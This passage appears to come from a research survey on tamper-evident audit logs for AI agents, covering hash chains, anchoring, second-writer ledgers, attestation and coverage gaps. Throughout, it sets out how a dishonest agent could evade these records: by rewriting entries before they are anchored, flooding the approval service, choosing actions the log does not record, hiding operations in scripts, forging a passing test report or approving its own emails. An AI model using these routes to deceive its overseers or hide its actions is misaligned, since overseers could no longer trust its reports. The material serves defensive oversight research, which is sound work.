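An outside intruder is hostile all along, so t_c is the moment it gains access. If an agent has access from the start and a malicious document later redirects it, t_c is the moment it reads the document. That moment can be hard to find. *HANSARD* includes attackers who poison an agent's memory, and a poisoned note might have no effect for weeks.

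For an agent with wrong aims from the start, t_aim is 0 and t_c equals t_access. Operators can't read the agent's aims from the log, but they usually know when they granted each permission. An operator who can't rule out wrong aims should therefore assume t_aim is 0 and work out when the agent could first have reached the logger. If that was in week two, the entries from week one are protected however bad the agent's aims were. If the agent could have reached the logger from entry 0, the operator can rely only on outside copies and anchors.

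Schneier and Kelsey propose using their scheme in a comparable case, on a computer controlled by a "marginally-trusted" person who intends to rewrite its history later. Sealing can help only while something, such as the tamper-resistant casing of an electronic wallet, keeps that person away from the secrets. The person has bad aims from the start, but t_c is the day the casing fails. A separate machine or a well-isolated account would have to keep an AI agent away from the secrets in the same way.

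Two of their other suggestions are less useful against such an agent. They base the frequency of reports to T on the expected rate of takeovers, but that rate doesn't apply to an agent that was wrong from the start, because no takeover occurs. They also propose that untrusted machines record one another's latest chain values, which helps as long as some machines are uncompromised. But if a company runs the same model with the same rights on a hundred machines, a fault in the model's aims is likely to affect all of them.

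### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built Agent Flight Recorder for disputes in which the operator may have been hacked or may want to alter the record. One of their examples is a coding agent that deleted a production database. Once their adversary takes over the host at time t_c, it can edit, delete, or reorder entries, or show different histories to different verifiers. Cryptographers call the last attack equivocation, or a fork.

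The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy check and its result
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources and environment behind it
- hashes of the code in use
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. It links the events in a hash chain and groups them into epochs, usually of 100 events. Within each epoch it combines the hashes in pairs until a single value, M_t, remains. It then computes the epoch root

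R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

and deposits the root on a public blockchain. Each root depends on the previous one, so a missing epoch leaves a visible gap.

To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a synthetic log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. They added the layers of protection one at a time and recorded how often verification detected the change. Verification raised no false alarms.

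| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and epochs | With blockchain anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions at the log's final event, which has no successor to expose a change. Epochs caught these changes because the recorder had already stored the event's hash in a finished epoch. The test slightly favoured epochs, since 10,000 events fill exactly 100 of them, and an event in an unfinished epoch would not have had this protection.

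The results for forks are the most informative about an attacker who controls the host. In the editing tests, the later hashes evidently stayed unchanged, or the chain would have detected nothing. But computing these hashes requires no secret, so an attacker on the host could edit one event and then recompute every later hash and epoch root, producing a second, consistent history, just like a fork. The chain and the epochs detected none of the forks, and the anchors detected all of them.

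How much such an attacker can rewrite therefore depends on how often the operator pays for an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the processing that 100 anchors required on a test network and used it to project the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event per second. The last column is for a layer-2 network, which processes transactions cheaply and settles them on the main Ethereum blockchain in batches.

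| Events per anchor | Window for rewriting | Cost on main Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Fees change, and agents tend to act in bursts, so real windows and costs will differ. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds.

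The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search for guardrail checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. The designers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so an outside investigator might see a smaller benefit.

Completeness is an explicit non-goal. If an action bypasses the gateway where the recorder sits, the recorder never receives it, and the epoch chain can't reveal an event that somebody withheld within an epoch. Besides the classical limit on entries written after a takeover, Bindschaedler and colleagues list four others:

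- If the operator loses the stored content, an anchor proves that a log existed but can't restore it.
- The recorder does not capture the model's internal workings or communication between agents outside their tool calls.
- When the blockchain is unavailable, the agent continues to act and its events stay unanchored.
- An operator can delay anchoring, and only an outside party that watches for the anchors will notice.

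An agent that controlled the recorder from the first event could use such a delay to rewrite events to suit itself before anchoring them. If anchors were always on time, it could revise at most the latest 100 events. It could still invent events and anchor them on time, because the blockchain stores only the roots, which can't show whether the events happened.

As future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that can certify to a remote verifier what code it is running. The verifier would then only have to check that the running code matched a published build, rather than trust the operator to leave the recorder on. This should help against an agent with administrator rights, but if the agent had written the published build, its code would pass the check.

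### Which adversaries other designs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) do assume in *AuthGuard-R* that the planner may be hostile from the start. Their system protects robots directed by a language model, and they give the adversary full control of that model. The adversary can propose any action, invent explanations and adapt after each refusal. A separate gate compares every proposal with the operator's signed mission and writes the log. In their main example, a printed notice tells a hospital robot to deliver medicine to Station 103, although the signed mission names Station 101. The gate rejects the new destination and records its decision.

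In 240 trials with two models, the planners followed an injected change to the mission 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The agent here only causes events that another component records, so classical guarantees hold.

Chepuri and Srivastava's security game for the log starts from a stretch of log whose last hash the operator has already signed or anchored outside the log store, and it has no takeover time. The adversary receives the whole log and may change, delete, insert, reorder or cut off records. It wins if the altered log still verifies against the same hash, which they prove would require breaking the hash function. This guarantee covers whatever the operator anchored, no matter who controlled the machine at the time, so unlike forward integrity it still protects records when t_c is 0.

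The game does not guarantee that the records were true. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the gate writes them correctly, and say their guarantees no longer apply if an attacker compromises it. They must also trust eight other components, including the clock and the software that estimates the robot's position. Even without an attack, a faulty parser could translate two different tool calls into the same standard action, and the gate, though working correctly, would then log the wrong action.

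Nakrani's AuditWeave assumes a weaker attacker than Schneier and Kelsey did. It is a software library that records the evidence behind AI-assisted conclusions, for example in auditing or finance. Nakrani assumes honest recording, does not defend against someone who controls the storage and recomputes the chain, and leaves anchoring to future work. In 2,000 randomised trials, verification detected every edit, reordering, deletion and insertion. As Nakrani points out, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the trials only confirm that the software implements it correctly. None of the trials can have included an attacker who recomputed the chain, because that log would have passed verification.

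Two Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, propose standard formats for agent logs. One of them, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), addresses whether an agent may record its own actions. Sharif ranks agents from L0, which have no cryptographic identity, to L4, whose identity other parties check continuously. Agents at L0 and L1 may write their own logs. From L2 upwards, Sharif recommends that an independent component, such as a gateway, write the log and sign it with a separate key.

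These levels measure how well others can verify who an agent is, so the agents about which least is known are the ones that may keep their own records. Sharif acknowledges that such an agent could omit or alter records without anyone outside detecting it. *HANSARD* is stricter and requires capture to take place outside the agents' sphere of influence.

Sharif's signing procedure also conflicts with the recommendation to use an independent recorder. The procedure uses the agent's private key, and verifiers must check every signature with the agent's public key. A verifier following it would reject a log that a gateway had signed with its own key, as Sharif recommends. A signature made with the agent's key would show that the agent, or someone with its key, had approved the text.

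*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages a session's log, an optional signature and a verification script in a single archive. Stone states that a malicious agent could fabricate actions and still produce a valid chain. But the paper's list of threats covers only later changes to the log, impersonation, exposure of sensitive inputs and the reuse of old archives.

The format doesn't fully protect a log even against later changes. Each row's hash covers the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. If a row records a shell tool running "delete backup.tar" at 01:12, anyone who can edit the file can change the command to "copy backup.tar" without a key or a recomputed chain, and the hashes and signature remain valid. An optional feature stores a hash of the whole archive in the next one, which would expose the change, but only for sessions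 that produce several archives.

The verification script is another weak point when the agent may be dishonest. Whoever produces the archive also supplies the program that checks it, and that program could report success regardless of what the archive contains. A cautious recipient would need a verifier from another source.

Nian and colleagues put signed logs at the top of their grades for evidence integrity, but they don't name a particular attacker, and the order of the grades depends on the attacker. A signed log on the agent's own machine offers no protection against an agent that has held the signing key since entry 0. A plain log on a separate server that never changes or deletes what it has received would rank two grades lower, as append-only, yet it would preserve every entry as delivered. Nian and colleagues call integrity the foundation for the other four conditions of a sound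 audit: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. An auditor who applied their scale to AI agents would also have to find out who held the signing key and when they got it.

### The case for a narrow guarantee

Most of these designers knowingly exclude a dishonest logger, and they defend the choice. Nakrani argues that an evidence layer should document a process without judging whether it was correct, and that the scope of an integrity claim limits its value. Chepuri and Srivastava spell out the limits of their log game because they think designers often describe audit integrity too broadly. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude compromise of the host.

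The narrow guarantee is useful partly because people may also have a motive to edit logs. After an agent deletes a database, the administrator who gave it too many rights may have a stronger reason to change the record than the agent does. If that administrator acts after the entries were anchored, the classical guarantee works as intended. The guarantee is also cheap, since even anchoring the log every 10 events would cost only about $23 per 100,000 events on a layer-2 network. It gives investigators a fixed account to compare with other evidence, even if the account is false.

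The defence works only if readers learn the scope. Stone promises in the abstract that anyone can verify that "every action in an agent session is accounted for", but concedes in the section on security that the actions may be invented. Sharif writes that an agent with an independent recorder "cannot suppress or alter its own audit trail", although an action that bypasses the recorder never enters the trail. Someone who gets a pass from a verifier may never read the section on limitations.

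A verifier could print the scope of its check next to the result. For the overnight agent, the message might read, "These 400 entries have not changed since the anchor at 01:16. The agent's own harness wrote them. Nobody has checked them against another record."

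## An unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

In July 2006, John Kelsey recommended the protocol he had designed with Bruce Schneier in the mailing-list thread *Interesting bit of a quote*, where people were discussing how companies could keep records that auditors can trust. In the same message, he warned that the machine has to be honest when it writes the log.

In *Re*, a reply in the same thread, Bohm (2006) quotes Lynn Wheeler's explanation of why that condition had become harder to check. Auditors used to look for inconsistencies between paper books from different sources, but when a single computer system generates all the books, a competent hacker can make them agree. Kelsey saw the same problem in elections, where officials applied recount rules written for paper ballots to electronic voting machines. Bohm gave the example of registers of births, marriages and deaths. Clerks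 once wrote these in ledgers with numbered pages, which made backdated entries hard to hide. A database lacks that protection. Bohm suggested publishing a hash of the register every week, which would expose backdating but wouldn't show whether the clerk had entered a birth correctly.

Most AI agents' records also come from a single source, the harness. A harness can omit events it should record, or record events that did not happen, without anyone intending it.

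### Decisions lost in a crash

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a service that allows or refuses each of an agent's tool calls and logs its decisions in a hash chain. In one test, Shaw set the database to report an entry as saved slightly before it reached the disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, with at least one loss in every run. All the chains still verified, because the crash had truncated the log, without any attacker, by removing only the newest entries. If one of the seven decisions had allowed a $450 refund, the money would have been paid out with no record in the log of who authorised it.

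Shaw's remedy is to save the entry first and give no decision if saving fails. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen processes and full disks, the service handled 155,946 requests, and every decision it returned was in the log. Writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On a laptop, one customer could get a median of about 58 decisions a second before the slowest one per cent took longer than half a second. That is ample for one agent but might not be enough for a company running thousands.

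Even then, an entry shows only that the service made a decision. The service logged 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline, so an auditor can't assume that an action logged as "allowed" ran.

The operator also has to choose what happens when the service doesn't answer. In the strict setting, the client refuses the call. In the default setting, it runs the call, records in a local journal that nobody approved it, and sends the record on later. Shaw tested faults rather than attacks, but a hostile agent could exploit the default. Each worker process rejects new requests when it already has 64 in progress, and the client treats this as an outage. An agent that flooded the service could therefore get calls through without a decision. If it could also reach the journal, it could delete the records.

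### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao proves that no seal can make up for a missing entry. In the proof, an auditor checks a claim such as "a person approved every external email" by applying a rule to the available records. The rule returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

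Let a world, w, be one complete history of the period, including the records it left. Let R(w) be the records that the rule reads in that world. Lemma 1 states that if

R(w_1) = R(w_2),

and the claim is true in w_1 but false in w_2, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in w_2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w_1.

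Suppose an agent sends two emails with approval and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log shows the same two emails in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log cannot tell whether the agent sent an unapproved email.

Corollary 1 extends this to any evidence with the same gap. Suppose that in every world, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing the independent records the rule uses. Then a sound rule can never return "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have committed the extra violation and omitted it from its log. The claim would then be false but the records would be the same, so Lemma 1 applies.

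Corollary 3 extends the argument to cryptographic protections. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders cover only the entries that the agent's side submitted, so an omitted action changes none of them. An auditor with an outside checkpoint for every second of the night still could not support the claim.

The lemma can still apply when there is a second record, as in the earlier case where the signed log contains three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment through an authorisation server before the agent sends an email. The server has no approval for the fourth email. If the server's own log is complete, three explanations remain.

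| What happened | Did the agent send it? | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a route that bypassed its log | Yes | The claim is false |
| The agent sent it normally and the log lost the entry | Yes | The claim is false |
| A person used the same account | No | This email falls outside the claim |

All three leave the same records, so by Lemma 1 this email is undecidable. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which client program sent each message, and that extra field could resolve the case. Without the gateway's list, the auditor would not have known that a fourth email existed.

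Refuting a claim takes much less evidence. In the same constructed case, the agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The gateway shows the delivery, the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, and the authorisation server's complete log contains no approval. These three records refute the claim for the whole month, even if all the others are lost. Supporting the claim requires matching every email to an approval. If the agent sent 200 emails in March and the auditor matched only 199 of them, the claim would still lack support.

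### How far the model's premises hold

Zhao assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its log but never invents them. This assumption is generous, because a team member could email the press and log the message as the agent's, or an agent could log a safety check that it never ran.

The two corollaries hold without this assumption, since an agent that can invent entries can still omit them. The refutation is weaker without it, because in the press example only the agent's own log shows that the agent, rather than a person, sent the email. If the agent may have invented entries in that log, the auditor again needs the gateway to identify the sender.

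The model also assumes that the independent writers are accurate and that the log used to prove an approval is missing is complete. If an authorisation server lost entries, as Shaw's database did, a compliant agent would look guilty. Zhao includes a similar case, where a storage migration destroys an hour of the server's log, and classifies the affected email as undecidable rather than a violation.

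A third assumption is that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. An agent that controls its user's signed-in browser could approve its own email. The authorisation server would record the approval accurately, but the auditor would wrongly conclude that the user had given it.

### When the harness falsifies its own record

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify that record while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In 14 others, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

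This follows from how a hash chain works, but few deployed systems offer even the protection of a hash chain. Dai and colleagues also ranked the session records of the sixteen frameworks they audited for independently checkable records. Fourteen either kept no durable session record or rewrote and deleted parts of the one they kept in normal use. The other two only added to theirs, and one computed a checksum over it. None of the sixteen frameworks had a second writer for its record.

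SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, also leaves a gap in its records that nobody planted. It accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. Most of the missing calls were sent in parallel or had an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The harness did not run the calls it refused, so the record still covers what the agent did to the machine. But an investigator checking whether the agent tried to do something forbidden could miss the attempt. Across 365 records that nobody had altered, the comparison found 33 that would mislead a reader, all but two from SWE-agent.

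A careful reader might notice when a record is false. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and changed one thing in each copy by deleting, adding, or altering a message (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one). Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged copies without seeing the matching version.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
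|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. These rates are for careful forgeries, because the researchers reworked the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, did no better than chance at picking the altered one. Cruder changes should be easier to detect.

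Omissions were the hardest for the models reading the records to detect. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude expressed doubt about 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek expressed doubt about 11 of 14 honest records but only 8 of 14 with the missing reply. Claude flagged all 14 invented statements when asked the same question, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time.

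All three models also overstated the support for their answers. They classed 18 to 55 percentage points more of their quotations as corroborated than a mechanical check did. A reader who can't tell the agent's own claims from outside evidence will struggle to decide which parts of a record to trust.

### Comparing the record with a second one

The alternative is to keep a second account and compare the two by machine. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept outside the harness logs every request to the model and every reply, along with every process started and every file changed. A program splits both accounts into units, such as one message, one tool call's arguments or one tool's output. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record, it looks for

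L \ R, the units the record omits, and
R \ L, the units that the record contains but the ledger never received.

The second set contains both invented and altered units. For example, the false statement in aider's record did not correspond to any of the model's replies. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods that aider's hash chain had missed.

In later tests, the program read one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would. In the table, "clean records flagged" means records in which the program wrongly reported an invented or altered unit.

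| Records tested | Omissions found | Alterations found | Inventions found | Total | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 runs, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

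The number of false alarms in the first row depends on how many exceptions the program allows. Exceptions are needed because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the model, such as the output of the last tool before a run ends. The program flagged 37 clean records when it allowed only the exceptions named beforehand, and one after the researchers had read some of the records and added more exceptions. The second row is better evidence, because the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, they compared 199 clean records from these tests with the ledgers of unrelated runs, and the program flagged every one.

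The last row gives the result after the researchers decoded one harness's exported database. The scoring script chosen in advance couldn't read that export properly and counted only three of the harness's eight omissions.

They then gave a model the comparison rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a fabrication that the program would miss. It made 100 attempts over two rounds. The 65 attempts that used newly written text all failed. The other 35 copied something the model had written elsewhere in the run, and all of them passed, because the program checked only whether a unit appeared in the ledger. A forger could copy a true "all tests pass" from early in the night to a point after the tests had started failing. A stricter version lets each ledger entry account for only one unit in the record, with an exception for tool outputs. It caught every attempt in the second round,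 but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that the original rules had passed.

A ledger of model traffic can't expose a false record if the harness gives the model the same false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set up a harness to change a failed test's output into a pass before it reached the model or the record, so both the record and the model traffic showed the false pass. But the ledger took each program's exit code, which is zero if the program succeeded, from the operating system. These codes revealed the false passes in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

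In two of the runs with the altered harness, the model's work was still wrong at the end. Claude correctly reported this both times when it had only the harness's record. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly reported both times that the fault was fixed, because much of the ledger repeated the same lie.

### What a second writer needs

A second writer is useful only if the agent can't act without it. In the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the logging relay, and no other connection succeeded. Many real deployments are looser. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that authorises tool calls, sets out three ways to close other routes:

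- A program checks the agent's configuration and fails if built-in tools duplicate those behind the gateway.
- The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host's files.
- The gateway keeps all passwords and access keys, and adds them to a call only after authorising it.

The configuration check catches an operator's mistake, but an agent with a shell might add a tool afterwards. Locking the network is more robust. Keeping the keys at the gateway is the strongest of the three against misuse of outside services, because an agent that finds another way out has nothing to log in with. But it does not stop an agent from deleting local files, which requires no password. If designers treat completeness as out of scope, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do, the operator has to handle all of this.

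The second writer also has to be under separate control. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording at a gateway because someone may misconfigure or maliciously modify a recorder inside the agent's software. Moving the recorder to another process isn't always enough. In the early runs by Dai and colleagues, the harness inherited the login to the ledger's database and could have added entries under the other writer's name. None of the harnesses did, and the researchers later gave each writer its own login that couldn't write as the other.

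The operator controls the ledger and could rewrite it, but the model provider may have its own copies of the model calls that can be checked against the ledger. For the three harnesses in the first GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. This safeguard disappears when a model company runs agents for its own work, because the provider and the operator are then the same firm.

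*VET Your Agent* (2025) aims to authenticate an agent's outputs without trusting its host, partly by using notarised transcripts of encrypted web connections. Such a transcript could replace the provider's copy of an exchange, but would not reveal exchanges that nobody notarised.

The comparison can't verify the prompts that the harness writes, because the ledger receives them from the harness. The output of the last tool call before a run ends never returns to the model, so if the harness alters that output, the ledger has only the exit code to check it against. Dai and colleagues also tested only short coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms a week-long run would produce. The overhead is modest. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, although their own version used 2.78 times as much. The relay added about a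 millisecond to each model call.

### Estimating how much is missing

When actions take several routes and no gateway sees them all, an auditor may still be able to estimate how many are missing. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log has caught 60% of what the first one contains. If it catches the same share of all actions, the total is

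N ≈ (80 × 60) / 48 = 100.

The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither.

In a live test, Theodoro repeatedly cut off the programs that forwarded two activity logs, then estimated the number of actions from the logs and the system's final state. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop that ran them. Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had hit both logs.

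The method assumes that actions missing from the activity logs are as visible in the final state as the logged ones. In a simulation, Theodoro made losses 20% more likely for actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before, so nothing in the result warned of the error. A hostile agent would favour actions of this kind, such as changing a file, using it and changing it back. The method therefore suits accidental losses but is unsuitable for clearing an agent that may be hiding something.

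### A dishonest agent under an honest harness

In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the harness was dishonest and the model was simply doing its task. Operators who worry about their agents' aims face the opposite case, where the harness may record everything accurately while the agent tries to hide what it is doing.

Suppose the overnight agent copies a customer file and then writes, "I only ran the tests." An uncompromised harness records that sentence, and the ledger contains it too, because the model produced it. The two records match, so the comparison doesn't flag the false statement.

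| Who is dishonest | Example | Comparison with model traffic | Comparison with processes and files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness, in its record | It adds a sentence the model never wrote | Finds it | Not needed |
| The harness, to the model as well | It reports a failed test as passed | Misses it | Finds it through the exit code |
| The agent | It copies a file and denies it | Misses it | Can find it, if someone checks the denial against the file activity |

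The half of the ledger that lists processes and files is therefore the useful one against a dishonest agent. The automatic check covered little of that half. It compared exit codes but didn't test an agent's statements against everything the agent had run. Somebody would have to build that broader check and measure its false-alarm rate.

An agent can also hide its actions from an honest harness by putting them inside a script. Theodoro gave an ordinary agent a tool that runs many operations in one call. The harness and the gateway each logged the call and the script's text, but not the separate operations. Theodoro had predicted that the agent would use the tool for 5% to 30% of its actions, but it did so for 86% of 1,283 actions. Nobody had asked this agent to hide anything, so an investigator can't treat a preference for scripts as a sign of bad intent.

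*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a gateway that checks an agent's explanation for a tool call before the call runs. The gateway compares the agent's stated reasons with facts from other sources, such as the current policy and a separately maintained list of what each tool does. If a fact is missing, the gateway is not allowed to rely on the model's claim instead. This could stop an agent from passing off an upload tool as a test runner. But the prototype relies on other components to check the state of the system at the moment of execution and to protect the log.

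### Running the gateway in attested hardware

If the gateway is the second writer, the auditor has to know that it is running the right program. Agent Flight Recorder considers a trusted execution environment for future work. This hardware can certify the program by signing a hash of it (attestation), and it isolates the program even from the machine's administrator.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a program of this kind that wraps around a developer's agent. Everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls, passes through the program. With each response, the user receives a signed statement covering the program's hash and a hash of the user's input and the agent's reply. The developer can keep the agent's code secret. The signed statement does not cover tool calls, so a designer who wanted an audit log would have to add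 them.

Attestation would help most against a dishonest operator. If the operator replaced the gateway with one that skips certain emails, the program's hash would change and the verifier would notice. The operator would still control the machine's power, disk and network, and so could stop the gateway or withhold its log.

Knowing which program is running doesn't show that the program is trustworthy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies this hardware to the relays that carry requests to language models, notes that a hash is meaningful only if somebody has audited the source code and others can rebuild the same program from it. The verifier's software must also be correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests tying the audit to the program's hash, so that a verifier can rely on the audit without seeing secret code. This also covers the case where an agent wrote the gateway,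 as long as the auditor is independent of the agent and skilled enough to find a deliberate flaw.

The hardware does not make the log complete either. If only three of an agent's four emails pass through an attested gateway, the gateway will sign an accurate log of those three. Corollary 1 still applies, because the fourth email does not change what the gateway receives. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly notes that the hardware faithfully runs whatever code it receives and an audit trail records whatever the agent does, but neither can establish whether the agent's purpose was legitimate.

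An operator with limited time should therefore close the other routes first. Moving the access keys into the gateway protects against an agent that tries to bypass it, even if the gateway runs on ordinary hardware. Attestation is worthwhile when the log's reader has reason to distrust the operator, as a customer or regulator may after an incident. The two also work well together, because neither the agent nor the machine's administrator can reach keys held inside the isolated program.

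## An adversary that can read the logging code

An agent that maintains a company's servers can usually read the programs on them, often including the one that writes the agent's log. Many harnesses are also open source, so an agent may know the code even if the operator has blocked access to the files.

| What the agent knows | Example | What the knowledge alone allows | What the operator can do |
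|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Each entry carries a tag under a key that changes | Nothing, if the scheme is sound | No action needed |
| The keys | The current secret, A_1001 | Sealing false entries from 1,001 on | Replace the key |
| The coverage | The log records emails but not uploads | Choosing acts that leave no entry | Record more kinds of event |

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, security must rest only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

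Kerckhoffs's third rule was that keys must be easy to change. An army that loses a key can issue a new one, but if it loses a secret cipher machine, it has to design another. Petitcolas concludes from the two rules that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and those should be easy to replace.

The classical logging protocols follow this principle. Schneier and Kelsey published every step of their protocol and called A_j "the core secret that provides all of this scheme's security". An agent that has read the code still can't forge entry 990 without A_990, which the logger has erased. The forgery game already assumes that the adversary knows the algorithms, so reading the code doesn't change the security bound.

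The principle applies only to sound schemes. The flaw in journald's verification program was in public code for years, where any careful reader could have found it. Code can also contain a key or show where the logger stores one. An agent that gets the key this way knows more than the algorithm, and the operator has to replace the key.

### Why coverage is different

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a recent logging system and lists the system calls it monitors, about forty of the more than 300 in Linux. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file. The paper also gives the system's rule for dropping an entry that repeats an earlier one within a set time. Publishing these details doesn't weaken the seals, but a reader learns from them which actions leave no entry.

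To hide a recorded act afterwards, an agent has to forge or delete its log entry, which requires the keys. If the log never recorded the act, there is no entry to change, so the agent needs no key and the strength of the seal is irrelevant.

Coverage also includes the details of each entry. Nian and colleagues measure these separately from whether an action was recorded. Their action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and their record fidelity is the share of required details that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. A log that notes every database call but omits the queries and results has high action coverage but low record fidelity.

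They also prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant entries, an auditor can't decide from the log whether the agent complied. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a firm forbids its agent to email customer files to outsiders, and the log records recipients but not attachments. An agent that has read the log's format knows that nobody can enforce this rule from the log alone.

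### What the classical designs hide

In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, the logger encrypts each entry's data but leaves its type, W_j, readable. A verifier has to quote the type when asking the trusted machine for the decryption key. An intruder who copies the file can therefore see the number, order and types of the entries, but not their contents.

That is useful against an intruder who arrives later and wants to know what happened earlier. But an agent that has been working on the machine all along knows what it did. If it can also see when entries appear, it can match them to its actions and gradually learn which kinds of actions are logged, without reading the code or decrypting anything.

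Schneier and Kelsey expect a break-in to leave a warning in the log. This also assumes that the events that trigger a warning cover the attacker's method. The assumption is reasonable for a smart card with sensors that the attacker doesn't fully understand, but weaker when the attacker is an agent that has read the list of those events.

Bowers, Hart and colleagues (2013) built *PillarBox*, a forward-secure design that relays security alerts from company computers to a central system. Its optional "stealth" feature conceals not only the log data but also whether an alert has gone off, and potentially the rules that trigger alerts. They added it because an adversary who only watches network traffic can otherwise learn what the sensors react to.

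Stealth should help against an agent that can see the log's traffic but has no special rights. It is much less likely to work against an agent that had administrator rights from entry 0, because the machine must hold the alerting rules in usable form while applying them. It can't work against an agent that helped write the rules.

### How much common audit settings record

The gaps in coverage can be large even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) measured these gaps using 164 published programs that exploit flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They extracted the system calls in each program and compared them with the calls that seven sets of audit rules record. The study predates today's agents, and audit settings may have changed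 since.

| Audit rules | Average share of an exploit's calls recorded | Exploits with no call recorded |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | 14.7% | 60 (37%) |
| NISPOM | 12.4% | 77 (47%) |
| DSS | 10.0% | 122 (74%) |
| OSPP | 9.8% | 77 (47%) |
| STIG | 9.8% | 77 (47%) |
| Microsoft Defender for Linux | 10.2% | 80 (49%) |
| Earlier academic systems | 15.4% | 11 (7%) |

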